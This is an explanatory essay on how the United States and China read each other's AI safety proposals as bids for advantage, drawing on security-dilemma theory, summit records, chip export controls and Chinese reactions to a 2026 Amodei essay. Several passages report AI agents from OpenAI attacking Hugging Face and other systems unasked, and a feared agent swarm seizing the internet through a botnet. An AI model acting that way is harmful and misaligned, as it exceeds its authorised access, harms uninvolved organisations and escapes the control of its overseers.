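# Why the United States and China read each other's AI safety proposals as bids for advantage

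## What the two governments have proposed since 2023

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have each called for international rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety proposal is a call for rules, limits, tests or institutions that its author justifies by the dangers of AI. People in each country have often given the other side's proposals a strategic reading, taking them as ways to gain on a rival, whatever reasons their authors give.

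In September 2026 an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, drew suspicion in both countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China, as The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In a post on 14 September, President Donald Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

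Trump and the Global Times objected to different parts of what Amodei wanted. Trump objected to slowing down, while the Global Times objected to measures like the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei had also asked Washington to keep. Both complaints could therefore be right, or neither. Someone who is frightened of AI and someone who wants to hold back a competitor could publish the same proposal and give the same reasons for it, which makes it hard to tell a safety proposal from a bid for advantage.

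### Frontier AI and the dangers that the proposals name

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas an older system might only recognise faces. A rule for frontier AI applies to different models over time as companies release better ones.

Two dangers recur in the proposals. The first is misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system does things that its developers did not intend and that people cannot reliably stop. Amodei cited an incident in July 2026 as a warning about loss of control. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, another American company,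 attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Chinese officials also name both dangers, misuse and loss of control. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles published in English by the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, the Chinese government asked states to fight misuse by terrorists and criminal groups and asked developers to keep AI under human control. On 15 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to prevent "abuse and misuse" of AI and called for safeguards to keep it from getting out of control, according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the same briefing, *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026), by 邵 and 吴, the question to Guo was partly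 about AI and biological weapons. The English report has only a general question about risks.

The lists differ outside these two dangers. Amodei worries about economic disruption and about authoritarian states having powerful AI. In GAIGI, the Chinese government objected to using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

### The main proposals and meetings

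In the table below, the sponsor is the government that led the drafting of a text or hosted a meeting. A government that only attended or signed does not count as a sponsor.

| Date | Proposal or meeting | Sponsor | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) | China | Statement of principles |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | International summit with a joint declaration |
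| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Non-binding resolution |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Successor to the Bletchley summit |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | China | Non-binding resolution |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Successor to the Seoul summit |
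| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Thirteen-point road map |
| July 2026 | Founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | China | Intergovernmental body with 29 signatories |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI | United States and China | Talks between the two governments |

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced GAIGI on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Early in November, Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, both attended, and China agreed to the summit's declaration. China's presence was contentious in Britain. *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics,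 recounts that the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked the government to reconsider the invitation.

WAICO took a year to go from proposal to organisation, so accounts of it give several dates. Li Qiang, China's premier, announced the idea in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at the conference where China released its Action Plan. Xi put it to other leaders on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes both steps. WAICO was founded in July 2026, as the table shows.

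China is the sole sponsor of four of the nine entries and the United States of one. American officials took part in the summits, but allies hosted them. The one American entry dates from the presidency of Joe Biden, who had issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in 2025 and, as the Associated Press notes, issued a fuller one of his own only in June 2026. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), his vice president, JD Vance, made clear at the Paris summit that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety stood in the way. China has had the same leader throughout, but any statement about what the United States wants from AI rules needs to specify the date.

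The table leaves out American export controls on chips because Washington imposed them on its own authority and did not propose them to other governments as a common rule for AI. The controls still strongly affect how Chinese readers interpret the entries in the table.

### Who is speaking

Headlines often attribute these positions to "Beijing" and "Washington", which can make a newspaper's opinion look like a government's position. This happened in September 2026 with the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), whose "Cold War" language came from a Global Times editorial. The article also reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But the ministry had used those words three days before Amodei published the essay, in response to an American accusation that Chinese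 companies were copying American models by distillation, a technique in which developers train a model on the answers of a more advanced one. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the Global Times' own report, shows this sequence.

The Foreign Ministry gave a milder response when asked about the essay. Guo told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He did not accuse anyone of containment in the brief reply Xinhua published in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

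Statements by Trump and Xi carry the most weight because the two can commit their governments, though a social media post by Trump or a speech by Xi does not by itself change a regulation or create a treaty. Ministries and agencies come next. They speak officially but only within their own fields, such as trade for the Commerce Ministry and spies and hackers for the Ministry of State Security. The dispute over distillation took place at this level. The Korea Times traces it to a joint advisory in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction from American models.

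Editorials in a state newspaper are harder to read as government policy. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the organ of China's ruling Communist Party, as ABC Color notes in *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Its editorials are good evidence of what the party is willing to see in print, but they do not bind a ministry, and a diplomat can negotiate without mentioning them. The same caution applies to social media accounts with official connections. In late August 2026, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV demanded proof that American AI companies faced the same safety and audit rules before any "substantive" talks could start, Bloomberg reported in *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account may have been passing on the government's terms, as such accounts sometimes do. Terms posted this way also leave the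 government free to drop them later without retreating from an official position.

Companies can make commitments only for themselves, as the three steps of Amodei's plan show. Anthropic promised to carry out the first on its own, by giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what an employee has. The second is coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and he wrote that parts of it would be legally difficult without government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which only governments can undertake.

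The American government did not want what he was asking for. Trump rejected new guardrails two days after the essay appeared and mocked its author by name, which makes it hard to read the essay as American policy. Relations were already poor. The Associated Press mentions that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and that one of the more advanced models had been temporarily banned.

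Chinese readers still had some grounds for connecting the two, because Amodei wanted the government to maintain its existing chip restrictions. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that the essay reflected the views of some American officials. That is a fair claim about chips but a poor one about the slowdown, which the president had just denounced.

Scholars and commentators such as Xiang have no authority to commit anyone, and they disagree with one another. Xiang called Amodei's proposals "hostile". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, was suspicious of AI companies' motives but told the Global Times that safety rules should not be entirely zero-sum. Editors at a state newspaper choose whom to quote, so three interviews in the Global Times do not represent Chinese opinion as a whole. A scholar's location also does not reliably show whose position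 they are explaining. Lizzi C. Lee, who works at the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, described Beijing's difficulty most plainly when she asked, in The Korea Times, what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing power.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to pick one. English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for harm from accidents or from the AI system's own misbehaviour, and "security" for protection against hostile people and states.

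Xinhua's English report on Guo's briefing of 15 September uses both "security" and "safety" where the Chinese report by 邵 and 吴 uses only *anquan*. In the English report, China puts equal emphasis on "development and security" and holds to "the bottom line of security". The same report refers to "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, a new "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0" and a revised classification of "AI safety risks". The choice of English word has also varied over time, since the 2023 English text of GAIGI used "secure, reliable, controllable" for what looks like the same stock phrase.

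*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and either word can mislead an English reader. A reader who sees "safety" may think only of models that misbehave, when the official also had foreign hackers or political stability in mind. "Security" may suggest a concern with spies in a sentence about reliable software. The surrounding words usually help. "Reliable and controllable", for example, suggests that the sentence is about the technology's behaviour. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, whose Chinese name includes *anquan*, was plainly writing about the state when he warned in September 2026 that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security".

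The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and sometimes the context doesn't show which is meant. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also gives the Chinese name, which literally translates as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". The English name translates *anquan* as "safety" and puts it before "development".

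## How the security dilemma makes an offer of restraint suspect

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, though neither may intend harm. The Chinese term, *anquan kunjing* (安全困境), contains the same *anquan* that gives translators of AI policy trouble. Scholars in both countries use the idea. 员 (2015), then a doctoral student at Peking University, studied the man who coined the term and argued that his work could help with present-day disputes.

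In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz traced the dilemma to groups living alongside each other with no authority above them. A government that fears its neighbour arms because no higher authority can protect it. The neighbour, which is equally unprotected, then has more to fear.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain that Butterfield blamed a failure of understanding. Leaders know they mean no harm and find it hard to imagine that anyone else could doubt it. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Butterfield and Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this mutual distrust, while Herz was more hopeful.

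In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but a fleet strong enough for that could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own ships could harm Germany.

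### Why two willing states may still fail to cooperate

Fear can prevent an agreement even when both sides want one. Jervis explains this with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather have stag than rabbit, but one who suspects that another will run after a rabbit has reason to run first.

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to slow down their AI development. Each would most like both to slow down. Its second choice is to carry on while the other slows down, its third is for both to carry on, and its last is to slow down alone. If these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the other government slows down, then slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and carrying on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only if *p* is above one half.

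Now suppose that slowing down alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, a government should slow down only if *p* is above seven eighths. Each government now needs far more confidence that the other will slow down, even though neither has become more hostile. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

The two sides may instead have the preferences found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, another standard game. Each would most like to carry on while the other slows down, but still prefers slowing down together to racing. A government with these preferences might propose a joint slowdown and then break the agreement.

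Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither country did.

### Interpreting a rival and responding to it

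Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two parts. In the dilemma of interpretation, leaders have to decide whether another state is arming to protect itself or to change things in its own favour. In the dilemma of response, they have to decide whether to deter that state or reassure it.

A rival's intentions are hard to interpret partly because weapons can serve both defence and attack. When George W. Bush's administration planned missile defences, it presented them as protection against a limited attack by countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics, including strategic planners in Russia and China, pointed out that the United States could also strike first and use its defences to stop whatever missiles survived. Another difficulty is that nobody can fully know what foreign leaders are thinking, especially when those leaders keep secrets and sometimes lie.

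If leaders mistake a harmless state for a hostile one and threaten it, they can create hostility that neither side wanted, which Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox. If they mistakenly trust a hostile state, they leave themselves open to coercion.

In his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two ways leaders go wrong, which the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* summarises. In the spiral model, a state punishes a rival, believing this will improve its behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

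In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession, believing this will satisfy its rival. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it will hold and may push far enough to start a war. The remedy in this model is to be unyielding. Someone thinking in terms of the deterrence model will see American restrictions on chip sales to China as prudent, while someone thinking in terms of the spiral model will see them as provocative.

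The handout lists conditions that help decide between the models, such as whether the rival is an aggressor and whether its demands are legitimate. It also lists a condition that matters a great deal for AI: concessions are more dangerous when they give a rival resources that add to its power, because a stronger rival may raise its aims. Computing power is such a resource. An American official could believe that China's aims are defensive today and still hesitate to sell it more chips. A Chinese official could believe that Americans are sincerely worried about AI and still refuse a pause that left China behind, since a later American government might use the lead differently.

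### The four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends in large part on two variables.

One variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying an enemy's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis suggests two tests. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, which matters most in a crisis.

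The other variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they build and get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack. They can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
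| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to feel safe at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

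Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. They had drawn this lesson from Bismarck's quick victories, so they prepared to attack early. The war proved them wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already had, they would have been living in the doubly stable world.

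In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) notes that a large literature links offensive advantage to more frequent war, but he questions whether offensive advantage must lead to worse outcomes overall.

### From weapons to proposals

An offer to limit weapons can alarm a rival as much as the weapons themselves. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the ten-point difference would make it possible for America to attack, and that if the Americans would not give it up, the Japanese people would suspect them of wanting to keep that possibility. The suspicion had some basis, since American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

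The limits under discussion in London applied to both countries, but they were not neutral. A rule that binds both sides still changes their relative position, because they start from different places and depend on different things. A government therefore has to judge an offer by its effect on the balance of power as well as by its stated purpose, even if it is sure that the other side is sincere.

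People who make an offer often misread the suspicion it meets. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that created NATO, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis uses the exchange to show how people can take an objection as evidence of guilt. Someone who thinks his proposal is obviously harmless will assume that whoever rejects it has bad intentions. An advocate of AI safety rules can easily reason this way about a government that rejects them.

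Suspicion of AI safety proposals usually takes one of three forms. The examples below use hypothetical clauses that would apply to both countries in the same words.

Freezing a lead means fixing present capabilities or rates of progress so that whoever is ahead stays ahead. A treaty could do this with the clause "No party shall train a model with more computing power than it has used before the date of signature." Each country would be held to its own level, and the country behind would give up its chance to catch up. If the treaty instead set one ceiling for both countries at the leader's level, the country behind could still close the gap.

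A country can slow a rival with a rule that burdens the rival more than itself. One example is the clause "No developer shall publish the weights of a frontier model", where the weights are the numbers needed to run a trained model. Its stated purpose could be to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would burden companies that win customers by giving their models away far more than companies that already keep their weights secret. A clause banning restrictions on chip exports would instead disadvantage the country that has the best chips to withhold.

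A country shapes standards by getting others to accept its definitions and tests. For example, a clause might require each party to "treat a model as safe only if it has passed the tests of the designated body." The country that staffs that body can write tests that its own companies already pass, forcing rivals to change their products. It can also decide what counts as harm. If "safe" includes political stability, as *anquan* sometimes does, a safety test could become a test of a model's answers to people about their government. Jervis observed that states treat international norms as part of their security, and that their efforts to protect those norms are likely to clash when they interpret them differently.

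All three clauses have a plausible safety purpose, but even if a government proposes one without thinking about the advantage it would bring, its rival will think about that advantage.

### Which world AI resembles

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a company's software for engineers to repair could find the same flaws for an attacker. A data centre can serve online shoppers and military planners on the same day without looking any different from the outside.

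Railways posed a similar problem in the nineteenth century, because a line that carried goods could also carry troops. Jervis notes that governments worry more about a rival's new transport links when the links have no commercial value, because only a military purpose can then explain them. Frontier AI has enormous commercial value, so a government learns little about a rival's intentions from seeing it build more. AI is also harder to watch than a railway, because a developer can copy a model or retrain it for a new purpose without outsiders seeing.

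Whether AI favours offence or defence is much less clear, and the answer may differ between fields. In computer security, a defender with a good model can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many hospitals and power companies are slow to install fixes. In biology, the attacker probably has the easier task, since a pathogen can spread long before anyone has made and distributed a vaccine.

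For AI, Jervis's test about striking first depends on how much a lead is worth. If the first country to build a much better model could disable its rival's defences, or improve its own models so quickly that nobody could catch up, being first would justify great risks. If the country behind can copy the leader within months, for instance by distillation, a lead is worth much less and both countries can be patient.

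AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, where offence and defence look alike, but its column is uncertain because it is unclear whether offence has the advantage. That uncertainty offers little reassurance, because leaders act on what they believe. The leaders of 1914 wrongly believed that offence had the advantage, and they still suffered the consequences of acting on that belief. If officials in Washington and Beijing think that a lead in AI will be decisive, they will behave as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world, and each will see the other's proposal to slow down as an attempt to win.

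Some AI rules are less ambiguous than others. In the disarmament talks of the 1930s, diplomats complained that any weapon could be used for attack or defense. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some things lay well on one side of the line, even if the line wasn't a fine one. A rule that companies must check orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous pathogens would give either country little it could use against the other, so it should arouse less suspicion than a cap on computing power.

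In an essay on arms control, Jervis also acknowledged that the theory treats states, rather than interest groups or bureaucracies, as the sources of conflict and cooperation. But private companies build most frontier models, so the theory explains little about a proposal like Amodei's.

### Rivals who want more than security

This account may be too generous to governments. Some states want territory or influence for its own sake, and no reassurance would satisfy them. Scholars call such states greedy and distinguish them from security-seeking states, which would be content to keep what they have. The American political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that states that wanted only security would have little reason to threaten one another, so a theory of conflict must include some greedy states. If a greedy state proposes a safety rule, other states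 are right to be suspicious.

Jervis gives the example of British leaders in the 1930s, who were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. They followed a policy that would have suited a Germany with limited aims, and the results were terrible. People who know about the security dilemma are more likely to make this error, because they have learned to see fear behind aggressive behaviour.

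NIPP (2021), a hawkish American think tank, goes further and calls the idea that American arms drove the Soviet Union to build its own "generally bogus". If NIPP is right, American restraint would not have produced Soviet restraint. NIPP is criticising a story in which one side acts and the other, a benign victim, merely reacts. That story deserves some scepticism, but the security dilemma does not depend on it, because two governments can frighten each other even if neither is benign.

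Schweller's objection is stronger, but I think it only partly succeeds. If every government knew that all the others wanted only security, none of them would need to fear an offer. But a government has reason to fear one if its rival might be greedy, even if greedy states are rare and the rival is not one of them. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". They say that leaders who have good evidence that a rival is a definite threat face a "strategic challenge" instead of a security dilemma. But those leaders still had to interpret the evidence, and they may have got it wrong.

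A government's greed does not settle how its rival should respond to a particular offer. A government that wants to dominate its neighbours can also fear losing control of its own AI systems, and a rule it proposes for both reasons may make everyone safer. The rival needs to know what the rule would do and how much it stands to lose if the proposer cheats.

Jervis suggests ways to reduce what a state loses if the other side cheats. Inspection gives some warning of cheating, and dividing a large bargain into smaller ones limits what either side can lose at each step. Two governments that distrust each other could exchange reports of AI accidents before they discussed limits on training, since neither would lose much if the other sent false reports. Honest reports would be only limited evidence of good intentions, however, because a greedy state can behave well while the stakes are low. Jervis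 also concedes that even perfect inspection cannot rule out a government becoming aggressive later.

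## The view from Beijing that Western safety rules are meant to hold China back

Chinese officials rarely deny that frontier AI is dangerous, but they complain that Western governments use the danger to their own advantage. They say the United States and its allies ask China to agree that AI needs rules, then write the rules among themselves while denying China the chips it would need to catch up. Anyone who believes this will see an American call to slow down as another attempt to hold China back.

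### What China signed and what went ahead without it

China took part in the first of the summits on frontier safety, and its part shrank afterwards.

| Date | Meeting or text | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed, with 27 other countries and the European Union |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley, statement on government testing of models | Not among the governments that backed it |
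| 21 May 2024 | Seoul, leaders' online session and declaration | Did not take part |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul, ministers' statement | Attended the meeting but did not sign |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first meeting in San Francisco | Not a member |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed, while the United States and Britain refused |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. At the same meeting, Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui said that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI, hinting that China would resist any rule reserving the technology for a few.

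On the second day a smaller group, made up of the United States, its allies and Singapore, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Much the same group adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. The network of safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, grew out of that session. So although China had signed the general warning, countries friendly to Washington did the practical work of deciding how to test models.

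A Chinese diplomat could also quote the Bletchley Declaration, although it does not quite support the complaint. Its signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, and a year later the United States convened a network that left out China, the world's second AI power. But the same sentence of the declaration also approves of "plurilateral" cooperation, which means cooperation among a limited group of countries. The network's members were also governments that had safety institutes or planned to create them, and China had no obvious counterpart to send in November 2024. The association that describes itself as China's counterpart appeared the following February.

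The Seoul summit gives the least support to the claim that China has been shut out. China had a representative at the ministers' meeting but declined to sign the statement, for reasons that remain unclear. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, did sign the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. At the later Paris summit, China signed the statement and the United States did not. Still, the Paris statement said little about the dangers of frontier AI, so signing it required little of China.

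### Safety talks and chip controls in the same season

Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The next day, Xi announced GAIGI, which objects to exclusive groups and technological barriers. Washington added more restrictions in December 2024, less than two weeks after the safety institutes met in San Francisco. Officials in Beijing therefore received invitations to discuss shared dangers and notices of new restrictions from the same government, sometimes in the same month.

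The timing of the first chip controls proves little by itself. They came a year before the first safety summit, and the Commerce Department justified them mainly by saying that China's armed forces could use the chips, without mentioning runaway AI. But Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, publicly described a broader aim in September 2022, when he said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips and certain other technologies. A Chinese reader therefore does not have to infer from the controls that Washington wanted to stay ahead.

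The present controls also have an intellectual link to AI safety research. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them largely to two sources, the first of which is "compute governance", the idea that governments can govern AI through the computing power it needs. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than copies of a program. Many researchers who developed the idea worried about accidents and misuse. But a government that can stop a reckless company by withholding chips can stop a careful foreign competitor the same way. A safety researcher and a strategist who wants to keep China behind may therefore recommend the same export rule, and outsiders cannot tell whose advice the government took.

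Anthropic had joined the two causes in public long before September 2026. In its statement on the Paris summit, it warned of serious risks, and its first demand was that democratic societies lead in AI, partly by controlling the chip supply chain. Chhabra (2025), who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that the Biden administration had not been decisive or quick enough in extending America's lead. The one point he most wanted senators to take from the hearing concerned access to advanced chips. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party".

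When Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, said the essay read like a Cold War playbook, a phrase Chinese state media later used against him. It observed that he treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, walled off from autocracies by supply chains and export controls. So people can form this suspicion without living under Chinese censorship or reading the Global Times.

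### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which Amodei says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

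He asks for "pacing" rather than a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want a pause in 2023 because, he says, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

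China enters the plan only at the third step. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking into account the difficulty of verifying compliance. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in order. Talks with Beijing could therefore begin before the democracies had finished writing their standards, but the outline gives China no part in writing them.

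Along with the plan, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines for making them, out of Chinese hands. Stan reports that he also asked for action against smugglers and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted action against unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and that he urged democracies, in nearly Sullivan's words, to maintain a lead "as large as possible".

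According to the Global Times, Amodei wrote that the measures would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" for three to five years, a period he called the most geopolitically important for AI. He also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

This is the best evidence for Beijing's reading, and it comes from the author himself. He wants American companies to slow down and Chinese companies to slow down even more, so that the gap grows. In security dilemma terms, he combines a real limit on his own side with an attempt to extend its lead.

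### How officials, newspapers and scholars in China answered

Replying for the Foreign Ministry on 14 September, Guo Jiakun said little beyond his complaint about fear-mongering. He also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. He neither accepted nor rejected the slowdown itself, and he had good reason to leave the question open because talks on AI were due later that month.

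The security ministry was more pointed. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes an essay published on 13 September by a top security official, apparently the minister Chen Yixin. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and warned of the risks posed by foreign entities with advanced capabilities. The essay appeared one day after Amodei's, so it was probably already being prepared and is weak evidence of a reaction to him. It is better evidence of what the minister already believed. Chen and Amodei each told their own public that powerful AI in the other country's hands was a danger.

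China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial practice, and accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolise computing power. Three days later Amodei, the head of an American AI company, asked Washington to suppress distillation and restrict computing power. The ministry's statement helps explain the mood in China, where commentators almost certainly connected it with his request.

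State newspapers went much further than the diplomats. The Global Times editorial said the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the costs of trial and error and the risks of losing control of AI worldwide. This argument deserves more attention than the insult about a Cold War playbook. It is sensible because a developer cut off from what others have learned about a dangerous failure is more likely to repeat it.

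The newspaper's news report was less careful with its evidence. It counted twelve mentions of China in the essay, which is about 3,800 words long. Amodei had written that global pacing would require the cooperation of China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but the Global Times reported that he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The shortened quotation sounds as though he ranked China first in the world rather than first among autocracies.

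Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, as claiming that Amodei and the executives who endorsed him, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and compared the executives' proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

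The comparison describes the plan's second step quite well, and Bletchley's second day too. It is less accurate about the third step, which exists because Amodei thinks pacing cannot work worldwide without China. China Daily could still answer that a country invited at the third step can only accept or refuse standards that others have already settled.

Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, gave the Global Times a more commercial explanation. Anthropic keeps its models closed and charges for access, so restrictions on Chinese companies would protect its advantage over Chinese models that anyone can download and run cheaply. The roboticist Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, argued that if people come to believe AI will decide the fate of nations, they stop regarding an AI company as an ordinary business and treat it as "strategic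 infrastructure", which raises its influence and valuation. Anthropic's valuation mattered at the time because the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing in June.

Commercial interest is plausible, but it is a different charge from containment and needs different evidence. A company may want to weaken its Chinese competitors for the same reason it wants to weaken its American ones. Xiao's explanation doesn't require the American government to have any plan.

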